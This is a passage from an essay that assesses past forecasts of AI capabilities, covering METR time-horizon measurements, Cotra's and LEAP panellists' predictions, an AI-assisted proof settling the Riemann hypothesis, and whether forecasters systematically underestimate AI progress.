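Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's graph greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He relies partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. By that measure, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks was still only a few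 hours.

Naam and Zvi can both be right, because they are looking at different tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR says agents do worse on messier work. But the scenario's larger claims were about AI doing research inside companies, so OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence about them than METR's graph is.

### Time horizons in 2026

Forecasters made many predictions about METR's graph because it had risen so steadily. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought a 50% horizon of 8 hours was plausible by August 2025. The longest horizon at that point was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but well short of the pace he had thought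 plausible.

After that, the forecasts that missed were mostly too low. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR* (2025), a prediction market, gave about a 62% chance that the best time horizon among models released by the end of August 2026 would be less than 12 hours. By May, METR had measured a time horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

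In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave her a little less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because the trend might have accelerated. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

Cotra, who had since joined METR, gave up on the forecast a few weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that 24 hours now seemed much too low and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

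In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. So far, Cotra's January median looks much better than her February guess. At that rate, reaching 100 hours would take almost seven months, and only six weeks of the year remained. Growth over those six weeks would bring the figure to about 35 hours, still inside her original range.

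But METR had changed the tasks. Its old set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the new one includes much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), more open-ended ones. A 27-hour horizon on these harder tasks might correspond to a longer one on the old tasks, but nobody can say how much longer. Cotra had predicted in January that METR would need new tasks, which would change the mix somewhat, but she did not adjust her forecast for this. Her forecast was close to the published number, but it is hard to tell how close it was to the quantity she meant to predict.

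The February guess was also a large revision based on one noisy measurement. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. After an earlier update to its tasks, METR had only 31 that were at least 8 hours long, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that people had been timed on only 5 of those. METR relied on estimates for the rest.

Some of Cotra's future colleagues had been about as accurate. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* reports a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave a 68% probability to a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% to one above 32 hours. These averages imply a 39% chance of a horizon between 16 and 32 hours, the range that contains the November figure.

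LEAP's panellists forecast the 80% horizon, and their median forecasts proved too low almost immediately. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

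On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast. The other two medians could be right only if the record rose by less than half an hour over the remaining seven-plus months, a sharp slowdown after it had doubled in less than three weeks. The panellists had in effect predicted roughly one doubling in eight months, close to the old long-run trend and much slower than the recent one.

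### A Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP had also asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when 277 experts answered the survey in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040.

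In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Judged only on its prediction for 2040, the median forecast was therefore decent, with a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

The timing makes the forecast look much worse. The experts had allowed more than 15 years, and the proof took about 14 months. If the 60% had been spread over the period at a constant rate, the chance of a solution by the end of November 2026 would have been only about 7%. Anyone who expected progress to speed up would have put it lower still. But the experts may have thought that success would come soon or not at all. Separate forecasts for several years would show which view they held. A forecaster who gives only a single distant date is not penalized if the event happens 14 years early.

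The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all of LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. But the median here is for one question about one kind of achievement, in a field where AI has done unusually well.

### Do people underestimate AI?

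Most of the large errors were underestimates: MATH in 2022, the tournament's four AI questions, Cybench, revenue, and the forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 about time horizons and the Millennium Prize Problems. The overestimates on SWE-bench Verified were smaller. This pattern alone may not show that people systematically underestimate AI, or justify adjusting every forecast upward.

The limits of a benchmark's scale explain some of this pattern. A record can't fall or exceed 100%, so when the record on MATH was 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. The survey's forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified started from a record of 71.7%, so it could be up to 16 points too high but only 12 too low. Large underestimates are possible much more often than large overestimates because people prefer to forecast benchmarks that models still do badly on, since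 there is little to learn from one that models have nearly solved.

Percentiles avoid this problem. If a group's distributions are right, results should fall above its medians about half the time, however close the scores are to the bottom or top of the scale. In the 2025 survey, four of the five benchmark results were above the median. That happens by chance 16% of the time, even if the results are independent, and two of the four were above it by less than a point on their scales. The survey is therefore weak evidence of bias among its respondents. The early Hypermind forecasts and the tournament are much stronger evidence, because the results fell far into the tails of the forecast distributions.

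Forecast accuracy also varied with how far scores had risen from the floor. Forecasters did worst when scores had barely begun to rise, as with MATH at 7% and FrontierMath before o3, when the record was 2%. They did better on RE-Bench, and on FrontierMath after the jump, when there was more of a trend to extrapolate. OSWorld and Cybench, which began at 24.5% and 35%, were in between. Five or six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits what one would expect from floor effects.

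Progress also sped up after some of the forecasts were made. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Someone who had correctly extended the trend in 2022 would still have guessed too low for 2025. The acceleration can't explain the miss on MATH in 2022, which happened two years before it began. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may be weaker for work that is hard to check.

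If a single change in how companies train models caused most of the misses, they are closer to one surprise than to many independent ones. The tournament's AI results, Cybench, the time horizons and the Riemann hypothesis may all have the same explanation, so a forecaster could look exceptionally skilled after guessing one thing correctly. Greenblatt's record shows that such a run of errors may be a poor guide to the next one. He had considered much faster progress plausible for 2025 than occurred. Then, according to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

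The forecasters also chose many of the questions, graded the answers, or did both. Steinhardt picked the benchmarks and judged his own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario, chose how to average the results and decided which descriptions had come true. Both were open about this and reported unflattering results. But people who publish forecasts and return to grade them are unlikely to be typical, and AI Digest's respondents had volunteered through a newsletter about AI. Their results are weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would do. The tournament is less open to this objection because its organizers set the questions and graded every participant. Its experts gave the AI results an average probability of only 24.6%, and its superforecasters gave them 9.7%.
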